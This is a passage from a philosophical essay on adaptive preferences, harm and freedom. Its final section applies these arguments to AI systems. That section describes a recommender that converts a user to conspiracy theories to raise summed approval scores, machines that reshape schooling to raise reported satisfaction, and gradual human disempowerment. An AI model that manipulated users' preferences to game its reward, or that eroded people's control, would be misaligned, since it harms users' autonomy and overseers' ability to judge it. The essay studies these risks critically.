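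Terlazzo is more concerned about what happens when a government adopts such a list. She distinguishes two kinds of respect that a government owes people. It shows *primary* recognition respect by letting them live according to their own convictions, and *secondary* recognition respect by acknowledging that those convictions are valuable. A government could leave the wife free to serve her husband and still declare, as public policy, that a life like hers is deficient. Terlazzo argues that a government following Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences would show the first kind of respect without the second.

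This is a good reason for governments to be careful about what they declare. It has less force against a philosopher who is only trying to work out whether the Deferential Wife's life goes well. A rule that nobody may say a person is mistaken about her own good would settle that question without discussion.

### Dorsey's challenge

Most of these verdicts depend on how the wife feels, what she wants or what she lacks, and hardly at all on whether she came to want so little because her options were closed. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey takes no stand on whether the typical examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Here is a reconstruction of the argument.

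1. If adaptation were what made a preference problematic, all adaptive preferences would be problematic.
2. Some are not. Bruckner describes Veronica, a talented tennis player who realises that she will never reach the Olympics and comes to prefer being a local star. Nothing seems wrong with her new preference.
3. If adaptation explained what is wrong in the troubling cases, removing it and leaving everything else the same would remove the trouble.
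4. It does not.
5. So something else explains the trouble, such as the loss of an important good or a lack of autonomy.

We can test step 4 with two women from the wife's town, Clara and Edith. Clara wanted to be an engineer until she was fourteen, when she found out that no college would take her. Within a few months the wish had faded, and she began to look forward to being a wife. Edith always wanted to be a wife, and would have even if every college had been open to her. At forty, they have the same desires and the same lives. Both happily defer to kind husbands, and the same colleges and employers are closed to them.

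A hedonist, or a theorist who counts actual desires, will say that Clara and Edith are equally well off, apart from Clara's few months of disappointment. An objective-list theorist or a perfectionist will say that both women lack independence, and that this is just as bad for Edith as for Clara. Apart from the disappointment, then, removing the adaptation removes nothing that is bad on these theories, so step 4 holds.

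The other theories may separate the two women. If Clara spent a week on a building site, she might want to be an engineer again, while Edith would be glad to get home. A theorist who counts informed desires could then say that only Clara is missing something. But that judgment depends on what Clara would want if she knew more, and a woman who had never heard of engineering could be missing the same thing without having adapted. For Sumner, Clara's contentment may not count if her preferences changed without her noticing. The problem would then be a lack of autonomy, which Edith could also have without adapting if her mother had drilled her into loving housework.

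One objection to step 1 is that a cause may do harm only in combination with others. Striking a match doesn't always start a fire, but it still helps to explain the fires it does start. Adaptation could likewise be harmless for Veronica but bad for people whose options were closed unjustly. The comparison between Clara and Edith allows for this, because the town treated both unjustly but only Clara adapted. If adaptation made a life worse when combined with injustice, Clara should be worse off than Edith, but according to most of the theories she isn't.

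Another reply is that people who adapt sometimes make a distinctive mistake in reasoning. At thirteen Clara liked engineering because it was difficult, and at fifteen she gave its difficulty as a reason for avoiding it, though she had learned nothing new about how difficult it was. Edith never made this mistake. But it doesn't follow from Clara's mistake that her life goes worse than Edith's.

Dorsey seems to be right about what makes a life go badly, but adaptation still matters as evidence. If Clara tells a visitor that she wouldn't have enjoyed engineering, he should remember that being shut out of the colleges pushed her towards that opinion whether or not it is true. A thermometer next to a heater likewise shows a high temperature whether or not the rest of the room is warm. The visitor needs some other way to find out whether Clara would have enjoyed engineering, since the pressure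 on her opinion doesn't show that it is false.

### Judging the life and judging the town

Clara and Edith may both be living well, but their town was still unjust to both of them when it closed the colleges. We could overlook this injustice if we considered only their well-being, but we might also focus on it so exclusively that we treat Edith's love of her home as a sign of harm.

Terlazzo tries to bring the two concerns together in *Adaptive preferences* (2015). She distinguishes accounts meant to explain well-being from political accounts meant to help reduce oppression. Because of their practical purpose, the political accounts are often less developed and easier to criticize. Terlazzo proposes adding the better-developed elements of the well-being accounts to the political ones. She also uses the political aim to show where the well-being accounts fall short.

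A year later, Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, offered her own account, which sets requirements for the options a person has but not for the one she ends up preferring. Under this account, the case of Clara and Edith depends on whether they could have gone to college or earned a living, not on whether they should defer to their husbands. They could do neither, so their contentment does not excuse the town. A woman with a degree, an income and the protection of the law could choose to defer and still meet the account's requirements.

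This seems more respectful than telling all three women that deference is bad for them. Someone still has to decide which options matter, which will reopen disputes about value. The account also treats Edith's preference as suspect, although she would have had it anyway. That is acceptable if it means only that the town can't use her contentment as an excuse, but it would be unfair to conclude that she doesn't know her own mind.

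Whether Clara is badly off may also depend on the point in her life from which we judge. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another, because some experiences transform what people care about. At eighteen, Clara might have done better to be transformed by an engineering course than by marriage. At fifty, after years of caring about her husband and her home, she may get more from her marriage than she would now get from engineering. Terlazzo thinks this is possible on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. If Terlazzo is right, a reformer can tell Clara that the town deprived her of a better life without implying that she should leave her current one.

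The same goes for the Deferential Wife. The table compares her life with the one she would have had as a surveyor if the town had treated girls like boys. Nearly everyone is less well off than they could have been, so a "yes" in the middle column isn't alarming by itself. The theories give much less support to the claim that she is badly off. Readers who feel sure that she is may be imagining a cruel husband or a cold house, but Hill's example requires neither.

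| Theory | Is she less well off than she could have been? | Is she badly off? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Only if she would have had more pleasure as a surveyor | No |
| Actual desires | Yes by the total satisfied, no by the proportion | No |
| Informed desires | Only if the facts would change what she wants | Only if she lacks most of what she would then want |
| Informed desires, with Superson's condition | Yes | Only if she lacks most of what she would want as an equal |
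| Sumner's authentic happiness | If she is autonomous, only if surveying would have satisfied her more; otherwise unclear | No if she is autonomous; otherwise unclear |
| Objective list | Yes | Only if her other goods can't make up for her lack of independence |
| Perfectionism | Yes | Probably, if planning one's own life is central to being human |

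## Can people be harmed by losing options they never had or no longer want?

Even if the Deferential Wife is not badly off, someone may have harmed her. A thief who takes half of a banker's fortune harms him even if he is still rich. A man who inherited a painful disease is badly off, but perhaps nobody harmed him. To decide whether closing an option harmed someone, we need to know whether to compare that person's life with anything and, if so, with what.

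### Two accounts of harm

On the comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If a clerk steals a cheque on its way to a widow, she is no poorer than she was yesterday, but she is poorer than she would have been if the cheque had arrived. Let *W* stand for how well her life goes. The theft harms her if

*W*(her life with the theft) < *W*(her life without it).

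On the non-comparative account, an event harms a person if it puts her in a bad state, whatever her life would otherwise have been like. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives pain, early death and bodily damage as examples.

Both accounts have trouble with some cases. Suppose a blow to the head reduces a brilliant mathematician to average intelligence. Average intelligence is not a bad state, so on the non-comparative account it's hard to explain why the blow harmed her, apart from the pain. The comparative account has trouble when someone else would have caused the same loss. If a town council closes a college that a bishop would otherwise have closed the same day, the council leaves the students no worse off than they would have been, yet it seems to have harmed them.

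### Clara and her daughter

Suppose the colleges admitted women until Clara was fourteen, when the town council voted to bar them, ending her hopes of becoming an engineer. Clara remembers the old rule but no longer minds the new one. Her daughter Nora, born ten years after the vote, has never wanted to study.

On the comparative account, the vote harmed Clara if she would have had a better life as an engineer, even though she is now content. A utilitarian can also find a loss in the case of Elster's fox by comparing his life with the one he would have had if the grapes had stayed within reach. He would have gone on liking them, and he might have been happier eating grapes than he is eating berries. Elster's utilitarian saw no harm in keeping the fox from grapes he thought sour, which is right if we imagine giving grapes to the fox who now despises them.

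A desire theorist must also decide whether Clara's old wish still counts. If it doesn't, the town can reduce the harm just by waiting for the wish to fade. But not every past wish can count. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If he hates the idea at fifty, he has little reason to take the ride for his younger self's sake. Perhaps a past wish counts only if the person gave it up because it had become hopeless. That would distinguish Clara from the boy, who outgrew his wish, but Clara may not know why hers faded.

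On the non-comparative account, the vote certainly harmed Clara while she was disappointed. Whether it went on harming her depends on whether having no higher education is a bad state in itself.

Nora may have been harmed by losing something she never had. A swindler who cheats a man out of his farm can leave the man's future granddaughter worse off, because she would have inherited it, even if she never knows about the farm or wants it. Similarly, if the colleges had stayed open, Nora might have visited one, liked it, and had a better life as a result. If she would have, the vote harmed her too.

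### The non-identity problem

This comparison assumes that Nora would have existed if the colleges had stayed open. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, distinguished future people, who will exist whatever we choose, from possible people, who will exist only if we make a particular choice. Nora was probably a possible person when the council voted. Because no college would take her, Clara stayed in town and married a baker at twenty-three. If she had gone away to study, she would probably have married someone else, or married the baker later. Any child she had would then have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would not have been Nora.

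Nora's case is an example of the non-identity problem. Her life is well worth living, and Parfit held that a person with such a life is not worse off than if she had never existed. On the comparative account, then, the vote did not harm her. It also did not harm the girl who would have been born instead, because that girl never existed.

The problem grows with time. Some children born soon after the vote would have existed anyway, because it hardly affected their parents. But as the vote changes whom more people meet and marry, the proportion of such children falls, and after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it. On the comparative account, the original closure would then harm nobody in the new generations, even if their lives were much worse than those of the people who would have existed instead.

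In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. The council may therefore have made things worse without making them worse for anyone. This is a good reason not to close colleges, but it doesn't give Nora a complaint of her own. The principle also gives no reason to keep colleges open if contented women like Nora live as well as the women who would have existed instead.

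Nora can have a complaint under the non-comparative account, because it doesn't require us to ask who else might have existed. If her lack of education is a bad state and the vote caused it, the vote harmed her. This argument is more convincing for a child born with a painful disease than for a cheerful woman without a degree. It also has a problem with causation, because if the vote caused Nora to exist, it also helped cause her toothaches, and it would be odd to blame the council for those.

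In *The Non-Identity Problem*, James Woodward (1986) appealed to rights instead. He imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still violated his rights. A college that turns Nora away because she is a woman may violate her rights in the same way, whether or not she would have existed under a fairer rule. It is less clear how the original vote could have violated the rights of someone who didn't yet exist, though it may have made later violations certain.

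A simpler reply is that closing the colleges and keeping them closed are separate decisions. Suppose the council considers admitting women again when Nora is ten, and decides against it. Nora already exists at that point, so we can compare her life with the one she would have had if the colleges had reopened. If that other life would have been better, the council's decision harmed her.

This seems the best reply where it applies, but it applies only if someone can reopen the option. Once an option is permanently closed, nobody can decide to keep it closed, so Nora can object only to the original closure, on which her existence depends. The comparative account therefore gives later generations a weaker complaint against someone who destroys an option than against someone who closes it but remains able to reopen it. This strange result is a reason to doubt that comparative harm is all that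 matters.

Some philosophers accept this conclusion. David Boonin argued in a 2014 book that none of the replies to it works and that we should accept it, however implausible it seems.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

Suppose the council defends its vote by pointing out that Clara now approves of it. Howard (2015) examined this kind of defence in *Transforming Others*, mainly in decisions parents make for their children. A parent who insists on piano lessons may tell her child, "You'll be glad I did it." The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this reasoning, describing parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise.

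As Howard states the principle, it is morally permissible for me to do something to you if I can predict that you will reasonably, and with adequate knowledge of your situation, be glad I did it. Being glad here means preferring that it happened, and she thinks it should also mean endorsing the decision, not just liking its result. If a father risks his son's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the son may be happy to have the money and still think the gamble was unjustified.

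Even a person's later endorsement of what was done to them doesn't seem to justify it. Howard retells a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. The clown recalled on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted his son's gratitude, since clowning was the family trade, but this didn't make it permissible to break the boy's legs.

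Howard finds part of the explanation in an example from John Rawls. A psychiatrist is considering shock treatment that would replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards she would endorse both her new beliefs and the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain her future approval only by pointing to the treatment, and that doesn't justify giving it. But Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly, because all our values have causes. A pianist may love music only because her mother made her practise, but she can explain what is good about music without mentioning her mother.

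Howard's solution is to consider how the person would feel about each available choice. The table gives four of her examples. Milo is the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

| Choice | Attitude afterwards if it is made | Attitude afterwards if it is not made | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
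| Working on a paper this evening | Glad | Regretful | Working on it |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, perhaps because he has adapted | Glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Giving a deaf baby cochlear implants | Glad | Glad | Neither choice |
| Sending Milo to school | Regretful | Regretful | Neither choice |

Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to help deaf people perceive sound, and doctors generally expect the best results with speech if a child gets them before the age of three. Howard thinks a deaf child could reasonably be glad later of his parents' decision, whether or not they choose implants. She concludes that they must decide on grounds other than his future gladness, not that the choices are equally good.

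The conclusion is different in the clown's case because breaking his legs takes away many of the lives he could have led. Following Elster, Howard argues that the father can't tell whether his son will approve because clowning is worthwhile or because he has few other options left. The father can see this problem even if he thinks clowning is the best job in the world.

The council is in a similar position. Clara will be glad whether the colleges close or stay open, but only closing them takes away her options. Her approval of the closure is therefore less reliable, and Howard's method favours leaving the colleges open.

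This seems right for Clara, but it depends on a judgement about which options matter. A boy with healthy legs also loses an option, since he may never be as funny a clown as his father, and he might console himself by deciding that clowning is silly. Howard says that a deaf boy's mother can reasonably deny that going without implants significantly reduces his options. Others would disagree, and the boy's being glad later can't settle the matter. Later approval can support a decision if the person has reasons for it that don't depend on her having adapted, but then those reasons provide most of the justification.

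The method also fails for Nora. She can be glad or sorry that the colleges closed, but if they had stayed open, she wouldn't have existed to have an attitude. She may have an excellent reason to be glad of the vote, because she owes her life to it. Many people likewise owe their lives to a war that brought their grandparents together, and they can reasonably be glad of how things turned out without thinking that anyone was right to start the war.

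### Creating people who are satisfied

The council might also claim that it did Nora some good by giving her many desires that her town fulfils. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, rejects this kind of claim. Assuming that only preferences matter, he argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, while a frustrated one is worse. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, if I make you want a red hat and then give you one, you are no better off than if I had left you alone.

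A ruler who shapes people to be content therefore does them no good by creating desires he can satisfy, but antifrustrationism doesn't imply that he harms them. On Fehige's view, if all her desires are equally strong, the Deferential Wife is better off than she would have been as a surveyor, because she has no frustrated desires and would have had ten as a surveyor. A woman who wanted nothing would be just as well off as the wife.

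In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines an extreme way of shaping desires, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates a strong preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine will badly want it to be even. A utilitarian who simply maximises satisfied preferences should connect the whole population. On Fehige's view, creating the new preferences achieves nothing, but deleting the unsatisfied ones still removes frustration.

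Zinke accepts some attempts to change what people want. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents may do well to interest her in painting. Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. The council broke this rule, because it could have let Clara study. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule, since its appeal seems to come from autonomy and not from the amount of satisfaction.

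Clara might have protested that she didn't want anyone to tamper with her desires. Zinke replies that a manipulator could remove that wish first. But suppose Clara wanted nobody to tamper with any of her desires, including this one. Zinke grants that nobody could remove this wish without frustrating it, but suggests that enough new satisfied preferences might outweigh the frustration. On Fehige's view they couldn't, because new satisfied preferences add no value. If past frustrations still count, then under antifrustrationism Clara has a complaint that no later contentment can cancel, while Nora has none, provided she wants only what the town allows.

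But suppose a woman lives happily for ninety years with one small wish unfulfilled. If only preferences matter and, as Fehige argues, satisfied ones add nothing, it would have been better if she had never existed. Most people will find that harder to believe than the idea that some new desires are worth having.

### The contented slave

The arguments so far have been about whether people lose well-being. But the airline in Woodward's example wronged the passenger it turned away, even though turning him away saved his life. A person who loses her freedom might also be wronged without being worse off.

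In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which is the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to a person, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons. A smoker who can't resist a craving he wants to be rid of may have all his doors open and still lack positive liberty.

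In a 1958 lecture, Berlin defined negative liberty roughly as being able to do what one wants. By that definition, a slave who came to want only what his master allows would be free. Berlin corrected the definition when he republished the lecture in 1969. He accepted that a man who learns to want only what he can get may be happier or safer, but denied that this gives him any more political freedom. He had already compared shedding desires to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off in the original lecture.

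Elster repairs the definition of freedom by counting only autonomous wants. Edith always wanted to be a wife, and on his definition she may be free, since that want may well be autonomous and she can act on it. On Berlin's corrected definition, however, the closed colleges make her less free, whether or not she would ever have applied.

This still doesn't explain why Edith should care about a door she will never use. In *The Meaning and Value of Freedom*, Hiruta (2014) attributes to Berlin the view that people are choosers by nature, and contrasts him with the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought people fulfil their potential and show who they are only through political action. On Berlin's view, a ruler who leaves people many choices in private life leaves them much of what makes freedom valuable, but on Arendt's view he may have taken away the most important part.

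In a 2011 article, Philip Pettit starts from Berlin's point about desires and argues that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose I must choose between door A and door B.

1. If B is locked, I can't make myself free to choose between them by ceasing to want B.
2. Now suppose B is unlocked, but a doorkeeper can lock it whenever he likes.
3. If the doorkeeper's goodwill were enough to make me free, I could make myself free by flattering him.
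4. It is absurd that I could liberate myself by fawning on someone.
5. So to be free, I need both doors to be open and no doorkeeper with that power.

Pettit is defending the republican tradition, which includes the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price. In this tradition, people who depend on a master's goodwill are not free. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes. Clara would also be unfree if the council let her attend college as a favour it could withdraw at any time.

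Step 4 is easier to resist than step 1 because charming the doorkeeper opens the door, whereas ceasing to want B leaves it locked. Someone who follows Berlin could say that I have gained some freedom, but less than it seems, because I still can't go through B *and* tell the doorkeeper what I think of him. This restriction explains much of what is wrong with having to flatter him. Pettit could reply by imagining a doorkeeper who never needs flattering. If I am still unfree in that case, it must be because of his power alone, but it is less obvious that I am unfree.

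Some philosophers think freedom matters only through its effect on people's lives. In their preface to *Preferences* (1998), Fehige and Wessels express the belief that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences". Someone who agrees can accept Berlin's and Pettit's accounts of what freedom is and still deny that a slave has lost anything important if his life goes just as well without freedom.

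In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who had done forced labour as a prisoner of war, imagined an island where well-treated slaves live better than the free people on a poor island nearby. Hare thought slavery might not be wrong there. But because real masters almost always abuse their power, he argued that people should hold firmly to the principle that slavery is wrong, and shouldn't expect intuitions formed in the real world to be reliable about such an unusual island.

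This explains well why we should distrust any actual master who says his slaves are content. It is less satisfying if we stipulate that the slave is safe for life and really is content. Suppose someone could free him without making anyone worse off, and he would be exactly as happy and fulfilled afterwards. If freedom matters only through its effects, there is no reason to free him. Many people will think there is still a reason, even if the slave himself wouldn't ask to be freed.

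## What would these arguments say of a world arranged by AI?

Hare could treat the contented slave as too unusual a case to guide policy. Designers of AI systems can't say the same of contented users, because they often train these systems on people's approval, and using a system can change what people approve of. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act according to human values, therefore face the problem Elster raised for utilitarians.

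### Serving people whose wants the system can change

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that their field usually treats a person's preferences as fixed. Citing Sen and Nussbaum, they ask what an AI assistant should do for someone who has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. If her preferences had changed only because she learned new facts, the assistant could reasonably serve the new ones, because they would be better informed. Adapted preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so the assistant needs another way to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should follow the standards people agree a good assistant ought to meet, such as leaving room for a person's values to grow without manipulating her. This is sensible, but people would still have to agree on which changes count as growth.

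*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the difficulty. Let θ be a person's state of mind, including her preferences and beliefs, and let *R*(*a*; θ) be the score she would give the system's action *a* in that state. If θ never changed, the system could choose the actions with the highest total score. But some actions change θ, and then the person before the change and the person after it may disagree about what the system should have done.

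In their example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first and scores it at −100. Once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores each further helping at +100. A common way to train recommender systems is to add up the scores that people give at each step, in whatever state of mind they are in by then:

*R*(*a*₁; θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂; θ₂) + … + *R*(*a*ₙ; θₙ).

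Converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, and every further step adds another 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he started out wanting never to see such material.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If her average score after the change can be higher than any average she could reach without it, a system that adds up scores in this way and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, however much she dislikes it beforehand. In the earlier example of two worlds, closing the open world eventually made up for ten years of misery for the same reason.

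They then compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. The table applies the rules to the two worlds. Each group preferred its own world, and people who had adapted to the closed world were slightly more satisfied. The last column assumes that the system could still reopen the closed world.

| What the system aims at | If people live in the open world | If people have adapted to the closed world |
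|---|---|---|
| The highest scores at each moment, by the wants people have at that moment | Close it | Keep it closed |
| The highest scores by the wants people have at the end | Close it | Keep it closed |
| The highest scores by the wants people have at the start | Keep it open | Keep it closed |
| The highest scores by the wants people would have had if the system had done nothing | Keep it open | Keep it closed |
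| The highest scores at each moment, without altering how people's wants develop | Keep it open | Keep it closed |
| The highest score at the next step only | Keep it open | Keep it closed |
| The highest scores by the wants that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
| Only changes that every version of the people would accept | Keep it open | Keep it closed |

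Five of the rules favour whatever people already have or want. They therefore protect the open world while it exists, but they would protect the closed world just as firmly once people had adapted to it. Only a designer who had decided in advance that people's earlier wants were the right ones would reopen it.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves. It lets a system act only if a person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction from every state of mind she could reach. This guarantees that no version of her loses, but they admit that it often forbids everything except inaction. The rule also ignores states of mind that she can no longer reach. If nobody in a locked-in world could ever again think like a citizen who governs, the rule would no longer count that citizen's objections.

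They also show that we can't tell from the numbers which rule is right, because the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, Bob might be a patient who dreads exercise and comes to love it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to rankings leaving out people's reasons. A woman who puts her career before her friends makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure. They want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about and why, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

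### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose five limits on how a system may change people's wants, and the settled world seems to stay within three of them. The system must not set a person's passing wants against her deeper values, and in the settled world neither includes a desire for self-government. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and the machines there don't lie. She must also endorse how things went in hindsight, judging by the preferences she has at the end. Most people in the settled world would, because those preferences have adapted.

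The fourth limit is harder to satisfy. It restricts how fast and how far a system may move people's preferences from the course they would otherwise have taken. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance over every step, so even a small shift exceeds any fixed allowance if it lasts long enough. With yearly steps, a shift of 0.1 units that lasts 100 years adds up to 10 units. A permanent change in what people want from politics would eventually exceed the limit, however gently it came about.

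But a system that ended hunger would break it too, since never going hungry also permanently changes what people want. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system isn't enough when their existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. In the settled world, the comparison would also become guesswork after a few generations, because nobody could know what people's great-grandchildren would have wanted under a different government.

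The last limit is that a system should preserve people's future options when it is unsure what they want. This would protect self-government early on, while opinions are divided. Once people have adapted and nearly all of them give the same answer, the system has less reason to be unsure, so the protection weakens.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines value as a lasting contribution to people's capabilities to flourish, and rejects satisfaction as its measure. The theory is meant for an economy in which AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing, which involves commitments that a person understands, endorses on reflection and can still revise. Ruan also sets minimum standards for agency, including the ability to refuse or leave, and says that more comfort or entertainment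 cannot make up for falling below them.

The settled world fails this test, since people can't leave the order. But the theory includes exit and revision in its standard for value, so it gives a hedonist who doubts that they matter little reason to change her mind. Ruan's other demand doesn't depend on that standard. The more a system influences what people want, the more we need measures of their well-being that don't rely on those wants. A hedonist can accept this, because she wants to know how people feel, not only what they have learned to say.

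### What users approve of

Some evidence already exists on how people rate exchanges that may reduce their control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect people's privacy, language models rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries. They looked for three risks: that the assistant would leave a user with false beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that ought to express her own values.

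Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of leaving the user with false beliefs. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for adopting the assistant's moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for adopting its decisions. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships, where about 8 per cent carried at least a moderate risk. Users usually requested these responses. They asked the assistant to say who was right in a quarrel or to write a message to a partner, and some sent the message as written.

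Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where users seemed to have acted on the assistant's moral judgements or sent its words as their own, and some of these users said the message "wasn't me". But it stayed above average where users had apparently taken on false beliefs and acted on them. These users had no warning like the one available to people who sent a message, who could compare it with what they would have written themselves.

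These results do not show that anyone's preferences had adapted. No option had closed, and a user who disliked the assistant's advice could call a friend instead. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may simply like to defer. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat approval in the moment as evidence that people have kept control.

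Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to draw out risky replies. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not make risky ones much more or less common. This kind of training may therefore not make the problem worse, but developers can't rely on it to correct the problem.

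### Losing control without a fight

Small acts of deference might together weaken people's control over their institutions. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings with the argument about "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. On that argument, as AI systems become better than people at more kinds of work, including making culture, they take over roles that people used to fill. The economy and other institutions then depend less on people, who lose much of their ability to steer them. For example, a finance ministry might let AI draft the budget because its drafts are better. Thirty years later, no official would know how to draft one, and parliament would approve whatever it received. This could happen without anyone seizing power, through steps that each seemed reasonable and were reasonable at the time.

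People might keep control of institutions they no longer work in. Pensioners, for example, don't work, but their votes count as much as anyone's. The argument also depends on the claim that formal powers weaken when nobody has the knowledge to use them, or when a government no longer depends on its citizens' labour. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet been able to observe it on the scale Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

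The measure used in the study of conversations wouldn't detect such a loss. Sharma and colleagues count a person as empowered in her situation if her beliefs are accurate and her judgements and actions express her own values. They point out that even a prisoner can meet this standard. Most people in the settled world could meet it too, since they know who rules and sincerely hold the values they live by. An auditor who checked every conversation between the machines and the people might find nothing wrong.

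### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose that nobody took the power to govern from the people of the settled world, but that society has become so complicated that any human assembly would cause a famine within weeks, even if the machines let it govern. Self-government is then much more like flying, in that people can't do it but no one is stopping them. Epictetus's advice to stop wanting it looks sound, nobody has a complaint against a ruler, and on Berlin's account people have lost no political liberty, because no one is interfering with them. They have still lost a central capability, but only on the view that political participation matters even when it is impossible.

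If a founder shut people out to protect her own plans, the complaint applies again, even after everyone has stopped minding. Gradual disempowerment falls between these cases. No one intended the result, but for many years people could have prevented it. Accepting the loss during those years would have been as unwise as it would have been for the women near Mahabubnagar to accept dirty water. A century later, accepting it might be sensible. A hedonist would judge their lives the same way regardless of whether anyone intended the loss or could have prevented it.

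Suppose people can vote the machines out every ten years but never do. Pettit's objection no longer applies, because the machines rule only as long as people let them. A utilitarian can also calculate the value of being able to reverse the decision. Say their rule has a 90 per cent chance of making each person's life better by 1 point a year, and a 10 per cent chance of making it worse by 5 points a year. If their rule is permanent, the expected gain over 100 years is 90 − 50 = 40 points per person. If people would notice a mistake and reverse it after ten years, the expected gain is 90 − 5 = 85 points.

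Being able to reverse an order helps people only if they notice that it is bad for them. If they have adapted to it after ten years, they may vote to renew it every time. They therefore need some source of information besides their own contentment. When an order is permanent, accepting it is wiser, but if people do rationalize what is certain, their acceptance is less trustworthy as evidence that the order is good for them. Permanence is also sometimes welcome, since many people would be glad to make the abolition of slavery irreversible.

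A third change adds outsiders, such as an island whose people still govern themselves and exchange visitors with the mainland every summer. If mainlanders spend a year there, sit on a council and come home just as content, their contentment is less likely to be sour grapes. The island makes their contentment better evidence without making them any happier. They might even be less happy because they now have something to hope for, like the soldiers with good prospects of promotion.

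Comparison with the island could still mislead. If the islanders are poor, a mainlander who dislikes her visit may be reacting to the food and the hospitals rather than to how the island is governed. The islanders may also be proud of their parliament because they have adapted to their own circumstances. The best comparison would be with an island that had the mainland's medicine and wealth and differed only in who ruled, but an island that depended on the machines for its medicine might not be very independent.

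The last change concerns who measures satisfaction. Suppose the machines run the schools and each year replace the courses whose pupils later report the lowest satisfaction with life. Former pupils who studied the history of parliaments average 7.8, because some grow restless, while other former pupils average 8.0. The machines drop the course. They have not lied or campaigned for anything, and anyone can still read about parliaments in the library. But after fifty years of such decisions, hardly anyone reads about them, and the rise in average satisfaction looks like progress.

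This strengthens Elster's and Ruan's arguments more than any other change does, because the system now partly produces the answers people use to judge it. It also brings the settled world closer to Zinke's preference adjustment machine. The reported contentment may still be real, so a hedonist can welcome it, but she has lost one way to check whether it is. If the machines left education to parents and never saw the surveys, people's answers would be better evidence. Adaptation would still affect them, since on Elster's account it doesn't require a manipulator.

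### Why the usual checks fail

People can ordinarily find out whether they are content because their lives are good or because they have stopped hoping. They can try the alternative, leave, compare themselves with others, or debate the question in public. Each of these brings in something from outside the conditions they have adapted to. If the same options are closed everywhere in the world, people have nothing outside those conditions to draw on.

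The machines could run a small trial by letting one town elect a council, but they could still overrule the council. The townspeople would learn whether they enjoy meetings and campaigns, but very little about what having the last word is like. A simulation would have the same fault, unless the machines deceived the people in it into thinking it was real.

Leaving is informative because people have to give something up to do it. If a country opens its borders and few people go, that is some evidence that the rest want to stay. In the settled world everyone stays, and nobody can infer anything from their staying.

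People there can read honest histories and compare their lives with the past. But people who governed themselves in the past also had diseases and wars that the machines have since ended, so a reader who shudders at the twentieth century can't easily tell how much of her reaction has to do with elections. The first generation could help her while they are still alive, because they remember what it was like to vote.

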